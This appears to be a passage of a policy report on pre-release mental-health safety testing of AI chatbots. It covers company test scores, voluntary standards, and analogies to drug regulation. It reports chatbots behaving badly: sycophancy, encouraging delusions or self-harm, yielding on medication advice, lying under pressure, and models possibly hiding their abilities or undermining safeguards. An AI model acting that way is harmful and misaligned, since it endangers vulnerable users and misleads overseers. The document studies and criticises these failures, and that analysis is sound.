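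At a summit in Britain that November, nine companies agreed to let government agencies test next-generation models before and after release, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. President Biden had also ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The companies meant their White House promise to last until regulation replaced it. Congress has not passed a replacement, so the promise is still voluntary.

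Testing has continued since the political push for it ended. The largest developers now usually publish a report, called a system card or model card, on a new model's tests.

### OpenAI's health tests

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance on ChatGPT and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to its standard safety tests. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm.

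In the first results, from test conversations OpenAI chose for their difficulty, the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model followed the company's rules on mental health in 27.3% of cases and its rules on emotional reliance in 50.7%. The version launched on 3 October scored 92.6% and 97.6%. Ordinary users would have met far fewer failures than these difficult cases produced. But the public had used the August version for seven weeks, and the standard tests did not yet cover delusions, so a poor score on them could not have delayed its release.

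By August 2026 the company was also publishing scores for medical answers and, for users under 18, for eating disorders. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that an updated model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with the eating disorder rules in 80.8% of difficult cases, compared with 63.5% for the model it replaced, but that the difference was not statistically significant. On a simple comparison, a gap that large would not be significant only if each model was tested on about 50 cases or fewer, which is very few for a product with so many teenage users.

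Common Sense Media points out that ChatGPT for Teens lets teenagers make the chatbot warmer and more enthusiastic, while OpenAI's rules for minors forbid the chatbot to encourage emotional dependence. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic, so a test of the default tone could miss problems that a teenager creates by changing these settings.

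### Two reports, a month apart

OpenAI published reports on GPT-5.6 Sol in July and August 2026. Both give the share of single replies that complied with its self-harm rules.

| | July report | August report |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-5.6 Sol | The original | An update for everyday chats in ChatGPT |
| Self-harm score | 94.5% | 93.4% |
| Earlier model used for comparison | GPT-5.5 Thinking, 91.7% | GPT-5.5 Instant (June update), 93.7% |

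The figures in OpenAI's July and August reports do not show that GPT-5.6 Sol improved on its predecessor and then got slightly worse. The two reports cover different versions and compare them with different predecessors, and OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings. In the July report, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI also merged two test categories and renamed a third. It warns in both reports that scores from different reports are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and test cases change. In September OpenAI changed its main measure again, to include a model's actions as well as its words.

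Each of these changes may be sensible, but together they mean outsiders can't follow one score from year to year unless OpenAI reruns the old models on the new test. OpenAI did this for several versions in the August report, so the comparison below is more reliable. The figures are the share of the chatbot's messages that followed OpenAI's rules in long conversations with simulated users.

| Subject | May version of GPT-5.5 Instant | June version of GPT-5.5 Instant | Its August replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol |
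|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

On self-harm, the share of messages that broke the rules rose from 3.3% to 9.9% between June and August. OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant but launched the model anyway, saying that undesirable replies had not increased in tests in live use ("online experimentation"). It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

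There is a reasonable case for that decision. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, the new model still did better than the May version, and it made far fewer factual errors on hard medical, legal and financial questions. ChatGPT has ample traffic for a live experiment with 100,000 relevant messages per model, which could probably detect a rise in failures from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000.

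But OpenAI did not give the experiment's size or the failure rates with its explanation. OpenAI had also written in November 2025 that live tests measure how common a problem is, while tests before release concentrate on very long conversations close to a "worst case". Good average results in live use therefore do not show that ChatGPT would respond well in a worst case, such as a suicidal person talking to it all night.

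The decision is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise, made after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, to block launches over behavioural problems even when user trials looked good. OpenAI had better evidence in 2026 than in 2025, because it looked for harmful replies and not just for replies that users liked. But it again gave reassuring user data more weight than a warning from a pre-release test. In September OpenAI reported that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects.

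### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has another test that is closer to ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use of their data, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then checked the replacements. OpenAI used the results to forecast that replies breaking its mental health rules would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of all replies.

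This method uses real conversations, so it avoids the artificial manner of simulated patients and gives a rate that applies to actual use. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so a rate of 0.02% would produce 200,000 such replies a week even if each user received only one.

However, the method cannot show how a conversation would develop with the new model, because the old model wrote every reply except the last. The test therefore cannot reveal whether the new model tends to draw people slowly into a delusion. OpenAI also cautions that its automated labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

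The same test predicted a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content. OpenAI judged that the model still met its "safety bar" because the absolute rate was low, but did not give a number for the bar in that explanation. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much worse the model would have had to be before OpenAI withheld it.

Some published improvements are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT short safety summaries that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, and reported that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%. That could mean the share of safe responses rose from 50% to about 70%, leaving about 30% unsafe, or from 70% to about 97%, leaving about 3% unsafe.

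### Do outsiders take part?

Outsiders mostly help OpenAI write its health tests or test its models after release. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop MentalHealthBench, which the company released openly in September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that earlier tests concentrated on emergencies rather than everyday conversations, such as those about stress or a difficult relationship. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included a section on the benchmark.

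Transluce, an AI research organization, ran the largest outside test. It simulated over 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 model versions from several companies, covering suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized information about how real people seek mental health support from their chatbots. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access so it could study how the chatbot apps differ from the APIs that most researchers use.

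Transluce found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes respond poorly in less clear cases, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Companies had already released all 77 versions, so the results could improve later models but came too late to delay the release of these. Giving outsiders access is the more important precedent, because a company that can let them examine its app after release has few technical excuses for not doing so a few weeks earlier.

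OpenAI already uses outside testers to assess dangers other than health harms. Its July report includes work by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the safety organization Apollo Research. They studied whether the model would undermine safeguards or hide its abilities. The report's health section consists of OpenAI's own tests.

### What the other companies promise

Anthropic published self-harm test results for its Claude models in December 2025. When a single message showed clear risk, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time. In longer simulated conversations, the figure fell to 86%, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic also had its models continue real conversations that earlier versions of Claude had begun, including some that had already gone wrong. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 70% of these cases.

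These three figures describe the same model, and publishing only the first would have made it look much better. Anthropic consulted suicide prevention specialists and also measured sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions. It did not name a score below which it would withhold a model. Claude Fable 5 led K-Bench's measure of risk handling in 2026, so newer versions may do considerably better.

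Google's 2025 reports on its Gemini models reveal less. Google's rules forbid medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus and content that promotes suicide, and staff outside the development team test models before release. But the reports mainly give the change in broad safety scores from one model to the next, and a combined score can improve while one type of harm gets worse. For example, if hateful replies fell from 60 to 30 while replies that encourage self-harm rose from 10 to 25, total failures would fall by 21%.

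Meta has relied more on restrictions for teenagers. After Reuters revealed in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed romantic chats with children, the company said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating with teenagers and to direct them to expert help. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. These promises cover how the product will behave, but they do not commit Meta to publish a test showing that it behaves that way.

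xAI's report on Grok 4.1, from November 2025, includes a sycophancy score. The new model was sycophantic in about 19% to 23% of test cases, depending on the version, compared with 7% for Grok 4. xAI released it anyway. The company's risk framework did set a numerical limit for a related fault, lying under pressure, but allowed any rate below 50%, and one version of Grok 4.1 scored 49%. A numerical limit protects users only if it is strict enough to stop something.

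Character.AI's main promises are about who can use its chatbots. When it barred minors from open-ended chats, it said it would also set up an independent AI safety lab. It did not promise that characters would have to pass a health test before adults could use them. A buyer of its technology in the current bankruptcy might not continue the lab.

| Company and date of evidence | Health-related tests it has described | Results published | Stated limit for release |
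|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025–26 | Self-harm, psychosis and mania, emotional reliance, eating disorders in minors, medical answers | Scores for each subject | A general promise to block bad launches, without a number |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Self-harm, encouragement of delusions, sycophancy | Detailed scores for self-harm | None for health |
| Google, 2025 | Promotion of suicide, medical misinformation | Mainly changes in broad scores | Internal review, without a published number |
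| Meta, 2025–26 | Training to steer teenagers away from self-harm and eating disorder topics | No scores with these promises | None for health |
| xAI, 2025 | Sycophancy | A score | None for sycophancy |
| Character.AI, 2025 | None promised; the company restricted minors' access | None | None for health |

Of these documents, only OpenAI's give results for all five of the harms that matter most here: self-harm, psychosis, emotional reliance, eating disorders and medical error. Publishing these results also exposed OpenAI's August decision to launch a model with a falling score to criticism that a company publishing no results would have avoided.

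### Why catastrophic risks have thresholds and depression does not

Several of these companies have rules that can stop a release. The rules are part of a frontier safety framework, which is a company's plan for dangers from its most capable models. OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The risk assessment in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers all three. The company tests whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level in each, and a model that reaches either level must have stronger safeguards before release.

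The rules affect what companies do. OpenAI says that when it concluded GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, it tightened security, required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely, and paused internal work that did not comply. When GPT-5.6 Sol got worse at handling self-harm, the company promised to monitor it.

The difference follows from how OpenAI chose its categories. Under the 2025 version of its framework, a tracked risk had to be severe, meaning it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also had to be "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. A chatbot that gradually worsens a user's mania fits these criteria poorly, even if it does so to many users. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and left it to the company's rules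 on model behaviour and use.

Frontier frameworks also mostly measure what a model can do. A more capable model may be better at designing a virus, so a capability threshold makes sense. Emotional harm depends more on what a model tends to say, and weak models can cause it too. Google's framework comes closest to covering emotional harm. It has included harmful manipulation since 2025, but it focuses on powerful manipulation that could cause harm on a severe scale.

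A company could set a health threshold without copying these frameworks. It could promise, for example, not to release an update whose self-harm score is significantly worse than the current version's until it has explained the drop. That rule would have delayed the August 2026 launch. It would also sometimes delay a harmless update because of a fault in the test, as any such rule would.

### What voluntary standards add

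The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a general framework for managing AI risks in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The supplement recommends testing before release and covers false medical information, content that encourages self-harm, and emotional entanglement with a chatbot. NIST advises organizations to stop deployment when a risk is unacceptable, but lets each organization decide how much risk to accept. Osier's maker could follow every step, decide that one bad reply in 50 from the companion app is acceptable, and launch.

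NIST does not certify companies, but a Texas law gives its advice some legal weight. The law, in force since January 2026, bans AI systems intended to encourage self-harm. A company accused of breaking it has a defence if it found the violation through its own testing, or through an internal review while substantially following the NIST supplement. The defence has limited value because few chatbot makers intend their products to encourage self-harm.

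In December 2024, MLCommons, an industry and academic group, launched AILuminate, a benchmark that tests a chatbot with 12,000 hidden prompts across 12 kinds of hazard. One is suicide and self-harm, which includes disordered eating, and another is specialized advice, which includes medical advice. AI evaluators judge the replies, and MLCommons gives grades from "poor" to "excellent".

AILuminate gives its top grade to chatbots that reply unsafely to fewer than 0.1% of prompts. The middle grades depend on how a chatbot compares with reference systems, so "good" means roughly as safe as those systems and doesn't show that the chatbot meets a medical standard. AILuminate scores single replies and has no category for psychosis or emotional reliance. The Character.AI therapist chatbot that gave in about Prozac only late in a long conversation could have scored well.

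ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organization manages AI. To comply, a company must set policies, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibility, keep records and correct problems. Independent bodies can certify that a company meets the standard, as one did for Anthropic in January 2025. The certifier examines the company's management system, not the chatbot's replies, so Osier's maker could earn the certificate with a well-run process that keeps approving a dangerous app.

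The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, focuses on AI in medical care. Its model card is a short form on which a developer states a product's purpose, test results, known risks and limits. In September 2025 the coalition and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued guidance on using AI responsibly and planned a voluntary certification for healthcare organizations that use AI tools. The certification would not cover conversations people have with Osier at home.

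| Standard | What a company does | Who certifies the result? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework and supplement | Identifies, measures and manages risks, with tests before release | Nobody |
| AILuminate | Submits a chatbot to hidden prompts | MLCommons grades the chatbot but does not license it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Runs a documented system for managing AI | Independent bodies certify the organization |
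| Coalition for Health AI's model card | Discloses purpose, tests, risks and limits | The developer fills in the card itself |

Hospitals and large businesses can give companies a reason to follow these standards by refusing to buy from those that don't. Consumers rarely have that power, and a lonely person choosing a companion app is unlikely to check whether it is ISO-certified.

### The Paris Call

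Governments and companies signed the newest international promise on 9 November 2026. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes it as a shared commitment to safe AI. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta, xAI and Character.AI are not on the list.

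Developers agreed to disclose their models' known risks and to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". This is weaker than the White House promise of 2023, which committed companies to outside testing without that condition. It also leaves open who decides what is appropriate, so a company that considers emotional reliance a minor risk can refuse outside tests for it without breaking the agreement.

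The declaration focuses on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, and does not name users' health as a priority. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, which would help keep the meaning of scores consistent between reports. They promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize. If a government recognized a standard for mental health tests, companies that signed would find it awkward to ignore.

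For now, nothing compels the companies that signed Macron's Paris Call to follow it. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

### When a promise becomes a marketing claim

A company can still break the law by lying about a voluntary promise, because the FTC and state attorneys general can treat the promise as a deceptive claim.

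Suppose Osier's maker writes on its sales page: "Before every update, we run 1,000 simulated crisis conversations. We release it only if fewer than 10 go wrong." In March the company releases an update without the test to meet a deadline. In April it runs the test, finds 14 failures and releases the update anyway. No law requires the test or the limit of 10, but both releases make the advertisement false. A regulator could prove that by comparing the dates of the updates with the test records, without showing that Osier made anyone ill.

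The regulator would have had almost nothing to check if the page had read "We care deeply about your wellbeing". This may be partly why phrases such as "safety bar" and "where appropriate" are so common. Lawmakers could remove the advantage of vague promises by requiring every company to publish its limits.

ChatGPT for Teens shows what a real dispute might look like. Common Sense Media's testers rated it an unacceptable risk and found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Protections OpenAI had described reportedly did not work as promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). OpenAI disputes the findings. A court would have to compare OpenAI's exact words with how the product worked at the time. If a company tells parents that they will receive alerts but not that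 the alerts may take hours to start working, the omission could matter as much as a false statement.

A promise in a technical report is harder to enforce than one in an advertisement, because the company can argue that customers never read it. California's SB 53 solves this problem for catastrophic risks by prohibiting large developers from making materially false statements to any audience about whether they follow their own frontier frameworks. The act has no such rule for promises about self-harm tests, so a prosecutor would have to rely on general consumer law.

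Even an enforceable promise binds a company only until the company withdraws it. Osier's maker could delete the sentence about 1,000 conversations, tell its customers, and stop testing the next day.

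## Is release the right moment to demand proof of safety?

A law could stop Osier's maker from dropping its tests, but legislators would still have to decide when the maker must prove the app safe. They could require proof before release, as the United States does for medicines, or let the maker launch the app and hold it responsible for any harm that follows.

Users cannot easily judge the risk themselves. Someone choosing a companion app can compare prices and personalities, but not the odds that the app will praise a manic plan after weeks of use. A bad update can also reach millions of people within days, and restoring the old version cannot undo a death or a psychotic episode. When a user is hospitalized, the family and the insurer bear most of the cost unless they win a lawsuit, so the company has less reason to test than everyone affected would want.

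Companies risk losing their reputations and customers when they sell a harmful product, but that risk was not enough to make an American drug company run a cheap test in 1937.

### Elixir sulfanilamide and thalidomide

The S.E. Massengill Company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, according to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981). More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats. A few simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger. Selling an untested drug was legal, and the firm's owner denied any responsibility. OpenAI's user trial of its sycophantic update in April 2025 had a similar weakness, because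 it measured whether people liked the product.

Congress responded with a 1938 law requiring makers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. A company could start selling 60 days after filing if the FDA did not object. Even so, the law kept thalidomide off the American market. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* describes how Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, judged the maker's safety data incomplete and resisted its pressure to approve the sedative. Doctors in other countries were prescribing it for morning sickness, and in 1961 reports began to link it to severe birth defects. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of cases worldwide above 10,000.

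In 1962 Congress expanded the requirements so that makers had to prove a drug was effective as well as safe, get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it, and report adverse events after sale.

The thalidomide case supports a duty to test before release, but with complications. In Clarke's account, Kelsey objected to gaps in the data, and the birth defects were discovered through patients abroad. Her delay protected Americans partly because other countries had already released the drug. About 20,000 Americans still took thalidomide, in what the Embryo Project Encyclopedia calls an unregulated clinical trial, because companies could send unapproved drugs to doctors to try on patients. A chatbot law that exempted "beta" or "preview" versions would similarly let companies give products to the public before showing they were safe.

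### Is a chatbot enough like a drug?

The comparison with Elixir Sulfanilamide is strongest for mass exposure. Massengill sent 633 shipments of the drug around the country before anyone knew it was dangerous, and a chatbot update spreads faster. But a chatbot is much easier to withdraw. Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the elixir, and with local officials they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. OpenAI took about 24 hours to replace an update to GPT-4o with the earlier version.

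Quick withdrawal helps only once someone has noticed the harm. The elixir caused kidney failure within weeks, and doctors in Tulsa raised the alarm about five weeks after the first shipments. Psychosis worsened by a chatbot looks like any other psychosis, so a dangerous chatbot could stay in use much longer than the elixir did. That is a reason to test chatbots before release, even though they are easier to recall.

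A test before release can establish less about a chatbot than about a drug. A drug's chemical composition stays the same for decades, so an old trial's results still apply to the pill on sale, but a chatbot may change every few weeks. A drug trial also fixes the dose and the condition being treated, while one person asks a chatbot for a recipe and another talks to it all night about suicide. California's default two-hour daily limit for children resembles a maximum dose, but nobody has established how much use is safe.

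The two drug laws also suggest different duties for different products. The maker of a general assistant could face something like the 1938 rule and have to show that the assistant does not do serious harm in foreseeable situations. The 1962 requirement, proof of effectiveness, makes little sense for a product with thousands of uses, but it suits an app that claims to treat depression, because a patient who relies on a useless treatment may go without one that works.

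Even for drugs, economists have disputed whether the 1962 requirement did more good than harm. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that it markedly reduced innovation. He estimated that patients lost far more by missing out on effective new drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases. But Steven Galson, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, that many drugs sold before 1962 did not work for their labelled uses and that the law made well-controlled studies the standard. Peltzman's criticism applies to proof that a product works, so it gives much less reason to skip the kind of cheap toxicity test that Massengill left out.

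### What would patients lose by waiting?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules for medical AI could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The concern is reasonable, though the Chamber's members sell such tools. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot research, says there are about 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider. How much a delay in releasing chatbots would hurt these people depends on how well the chatbots work.

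The Therabot trial is the best-known evidence that therapy chatbots can improve mental health. Researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot users received daily prompts for four weeks and could keep using the app for four more. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports average falls of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image.

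Those percentages compare Therabot users with their own earlier scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. The users improved significantly more than people on the waiting list, though the FDA's advisers doubted the value of waiting-list comparisons.

The trial's result also took a lot of work. The team had been developing Therabot since 2019. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. At that combined rate, a million users would need more than 260,000 interventions. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

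Later trials have found more modest benefits. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or neither for three weeks. On one depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups improved by just under half a standard deviation more than the group given neither. Neither chatbot group did significantly better than that group on a second depression scale, anxiety or well-being, and the therapy chatbot did not significantly outperform ChatGPT. The study was too small to show that the two chatbots are equally effective. But if they are close, delaying a new therapy app would deprive people of little benefit, since they can use ChatGPT in the meantime, with whatever risks it carries.

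A much larger trial had better results. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to an AI platform called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, Kai's users had improved by about two points on a 21-point anxiety scale relative to each of the other groups. More than half of that gap came from rising anxiety in the other groups, so waiting may have harmed these students. Oddly, group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety, and it may have been a weak comparison. Licensed clinicians reviewed signs of acute distress, and the researchers excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders.

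Other results are disappointing. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a year's access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers. Finding participants can also be hard. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of the chatbot Wysa among patients waiting for therapy on Britain's National Health Service. Researchers screened 2,161 patients, randomized 76 and lost contact with 30 of those 76. Depression changed by almost the same amount with and without Wysa.

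Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, reports that a review of 20 randomized trials of generative chatbots found a small average benefit for depression and no clear benefit for anxiety. The typical chatbot user ended up less depressed than about 58% of the comparison group; with no effect, the figure would be 50%. Under a stricter statistical method, this benefit could have been zero. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed patients beyond three months. Simpler software may do as well. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of studies of adolescents and young adults, found the most reliable effect on depression in chatbots that select from existing replies, while the effect of generative chatbots was not statistically significant.

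### How much does a delay cost?

Suppose a depression app would have a million users from its first day. Each month, 500 of them would recover who otherwise would not have. The app would also have a flaw that seriously harmed 20 users a month, and the company would need 12 months of public use to find and fix it. These numbers are invented.

If the company launches immediately, the flaw harms 240 people. A test before release with a 50% chance of finding the flaw would prevent 120 of those harms on average, but each month of delay means 500 fewer recoveries.

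| Delay for the test | Serious harms prevented, on average | Recoveries forgone | Recoveries forgone per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (a tenth of a month) | 120 | 50 | 0.4 |
| 3 months | 120 | 1,500 | 12.5 |
| 12 months | 120 | 6,000 | 50 |

The answer here depends on how long testing delays release. Almost anyone would accept the three-day test, because the serious harms it prevents outnumber the recoveries lost to the delay. Most people would still accept it if the app helped ten times as many users, although about four recoveries would then be lost for each harm prevented. A year's delay is much harder to defend. Losing fifty recoveries might be acceptable to prevent a death, but probably not to prevent a short hospital stay.

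Legislators therefore don't have to settle how well therapy chatbots work before requiring a quick test. Simulated conversations like those in VERA-MH can run in days, although they miss harms that build up over weeks. A clinical trial takes months or years and would be a poor way to find this flaw. If people in a trial the size of Therabot's faced the same risk as the app's other users, the chance of even one serious case among the 106 would be under 1%. The better reason to require a trial is to check whether the 500 monthly recoveries are real.

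Delaying an update usually does less harm than delaying a new product, because people keep the version they have. Suppose an update would raise the app's monthly recoveries from 500 to 510 but introduce the same flaw. A three-month delay would mean 30 fewer recoveries but would prevent an average of 120 harms. An update that fixes a danger is an exception, because every day of testing prolongs the harm. A sensible law would let a company release such a fix at once and finish the tests afterward.

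### Small companies, old tests and legal shields

A required test costs about the same whether a product has many users or few. A hypothetical $3 million trial would cost 6 cents a user for a company with 50 million users and $60 a user for one with 50,000. Large companies could absorb the cost and might welcome the loss of competitors. This is a strong argument against requiring trials of every companion app, but a weak one against requiring simulated tests, which a small company can run for a few hundred dollars.

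Charging companies fees could shorten the wait when a regulator has to review the results. Meadows explains that a 1992 law made drug companies pay fees, which allowed the FDA to increase its reviewing staff by 60% and commit to faster decisions. A flat fee would again burden small chatbot companies most, so fees would have to rise with revenue.

Test results also go out of date. Kuta and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT between late 2024 and early 2025, mostly the GPT-4o model. By the time the study appeared in April 2026, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5 and its successors. Automated tests avoid most of this problem because a company can repeat them for every version. It is probably best to repeat a clinical trial only after major changes and to check smaller changes with simulations.

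A harder objection to answer is that passing a test may protect companies from liability. A company that has met a government standard can tell a jury that it did what the law required, and federal approval of some medical devices already blocks most state lawsuits over their design. Users may also trust an approved chatbot more than they should. Legislators could treat a pass as evidence of care without granting immunity, and give it no weight if the company ignored later warnings. They could do little about users' misplaced trust beyond requiring companies to state what the test left out.

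### Could controls after release do the job instead?

**Staged release.** The FDA's digital health advisers wanted therapy chatbots to start under a clinician's supervision, and the telehealth group ATA Action supports supervised "sandboxes". TEMPO is a version of this idea. Drug law has a precedent in accelerated approval, under which the FDA allows a drug onto the market on early signs of benefit but requires the maker to confirm that benefit later. A small first stage puts fewer people at risk but may reveal little. If the app in the calculation opened to 10,000 people for a month, the chance of even one serious harm would be only about 18%, so researchers would have to look for more common warning signs, such as replies that endorse delusions. Even a release to 1% of ChatGPT's more than one billion users would expose over 10 million people.

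The American Medical Association wants developers to report adverse events, and the attorneys general want a public log of incidents. The 1962 law required drug companies to report adverse events, and in 1993 the FDA added MedWatch, a voluntary system for doctors and consumers. Reports can reveal a danger that no tester imagined. But they depend on someone suspecting the chatbot, and many doctors don't ask patients about chatbot use. A low count could therefore mean that a product is safe or that nobody linked the harm to it.

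The consultancy Innolitics would accept less evidence before launch in exchange for close monitoring afterward, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants monitoring to count when regulators decide how much a company must prove. Unlike a drugmaker, a chatbot company can examine the conversations in which harm may begin. But it usually can't see whether the user then went to hospital, and searching private conversations intrudes on users' privacy. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen also warned the FDA that monitoring finds problems only after release.

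The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would rely on liability lawsuits. That would leave companies free to choose the most useful tests, which suits a technology that changes quickly. But a lawsuit comes after the injury, and the defendant may be bankrupt by then. Adding a duty to test, as Allie Maloney proposes for products that children use, would also give families evidence to bring to court.

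California's legislators required assessments for children, and the American Medical Association wants regulatory review of chatbots that diagnose or treat mental illness. Both approaches focus scrutiny on the people who are most vulnerable or most likely to rely on the product. In drug law, though, the rules on children added to a general duty to test. In 1998 the FDA required makers of selected drugs to study them in children. A court overturned that rule, and in 2003 Congress gave the agency clear authority to require such studies. California has required assessments for children without a comparable duty for adults.

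A rule that depends on treatment claims has another weakness. In its comments on the FDA's proposed risk grid, the Chamber warns that abrupt category lines encourage manufacturers to design around the boundary instead of the risk. The line between a wellness app and a treatment has the same effect.

### Testing and monitoring together

The app described earlier would harm 240 people in the twelve months before its maker found the flaw. If good monitoring found the flaw in three months, monitoring alone would reduce the harm to 60 people. Adding the test before release, which has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, would reduce the average to 30.

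With monitoring in place, a three-day test prevents 30 more harms but results in 50 fewer recoveries, or fewer than two lost recoveries per harm prevented. A three-month test prevents the same 30 harms but results in 1,500 fewer recoveries, or 50 per harm prevented. Good monitoring therefore weakens the case for a long delay much more than the case for a quick test. This holds only if the monitoring happens, so a law that shortened testing in return for monitoring would need to let a regulator suspend a product if its maker stopped monitoring it.
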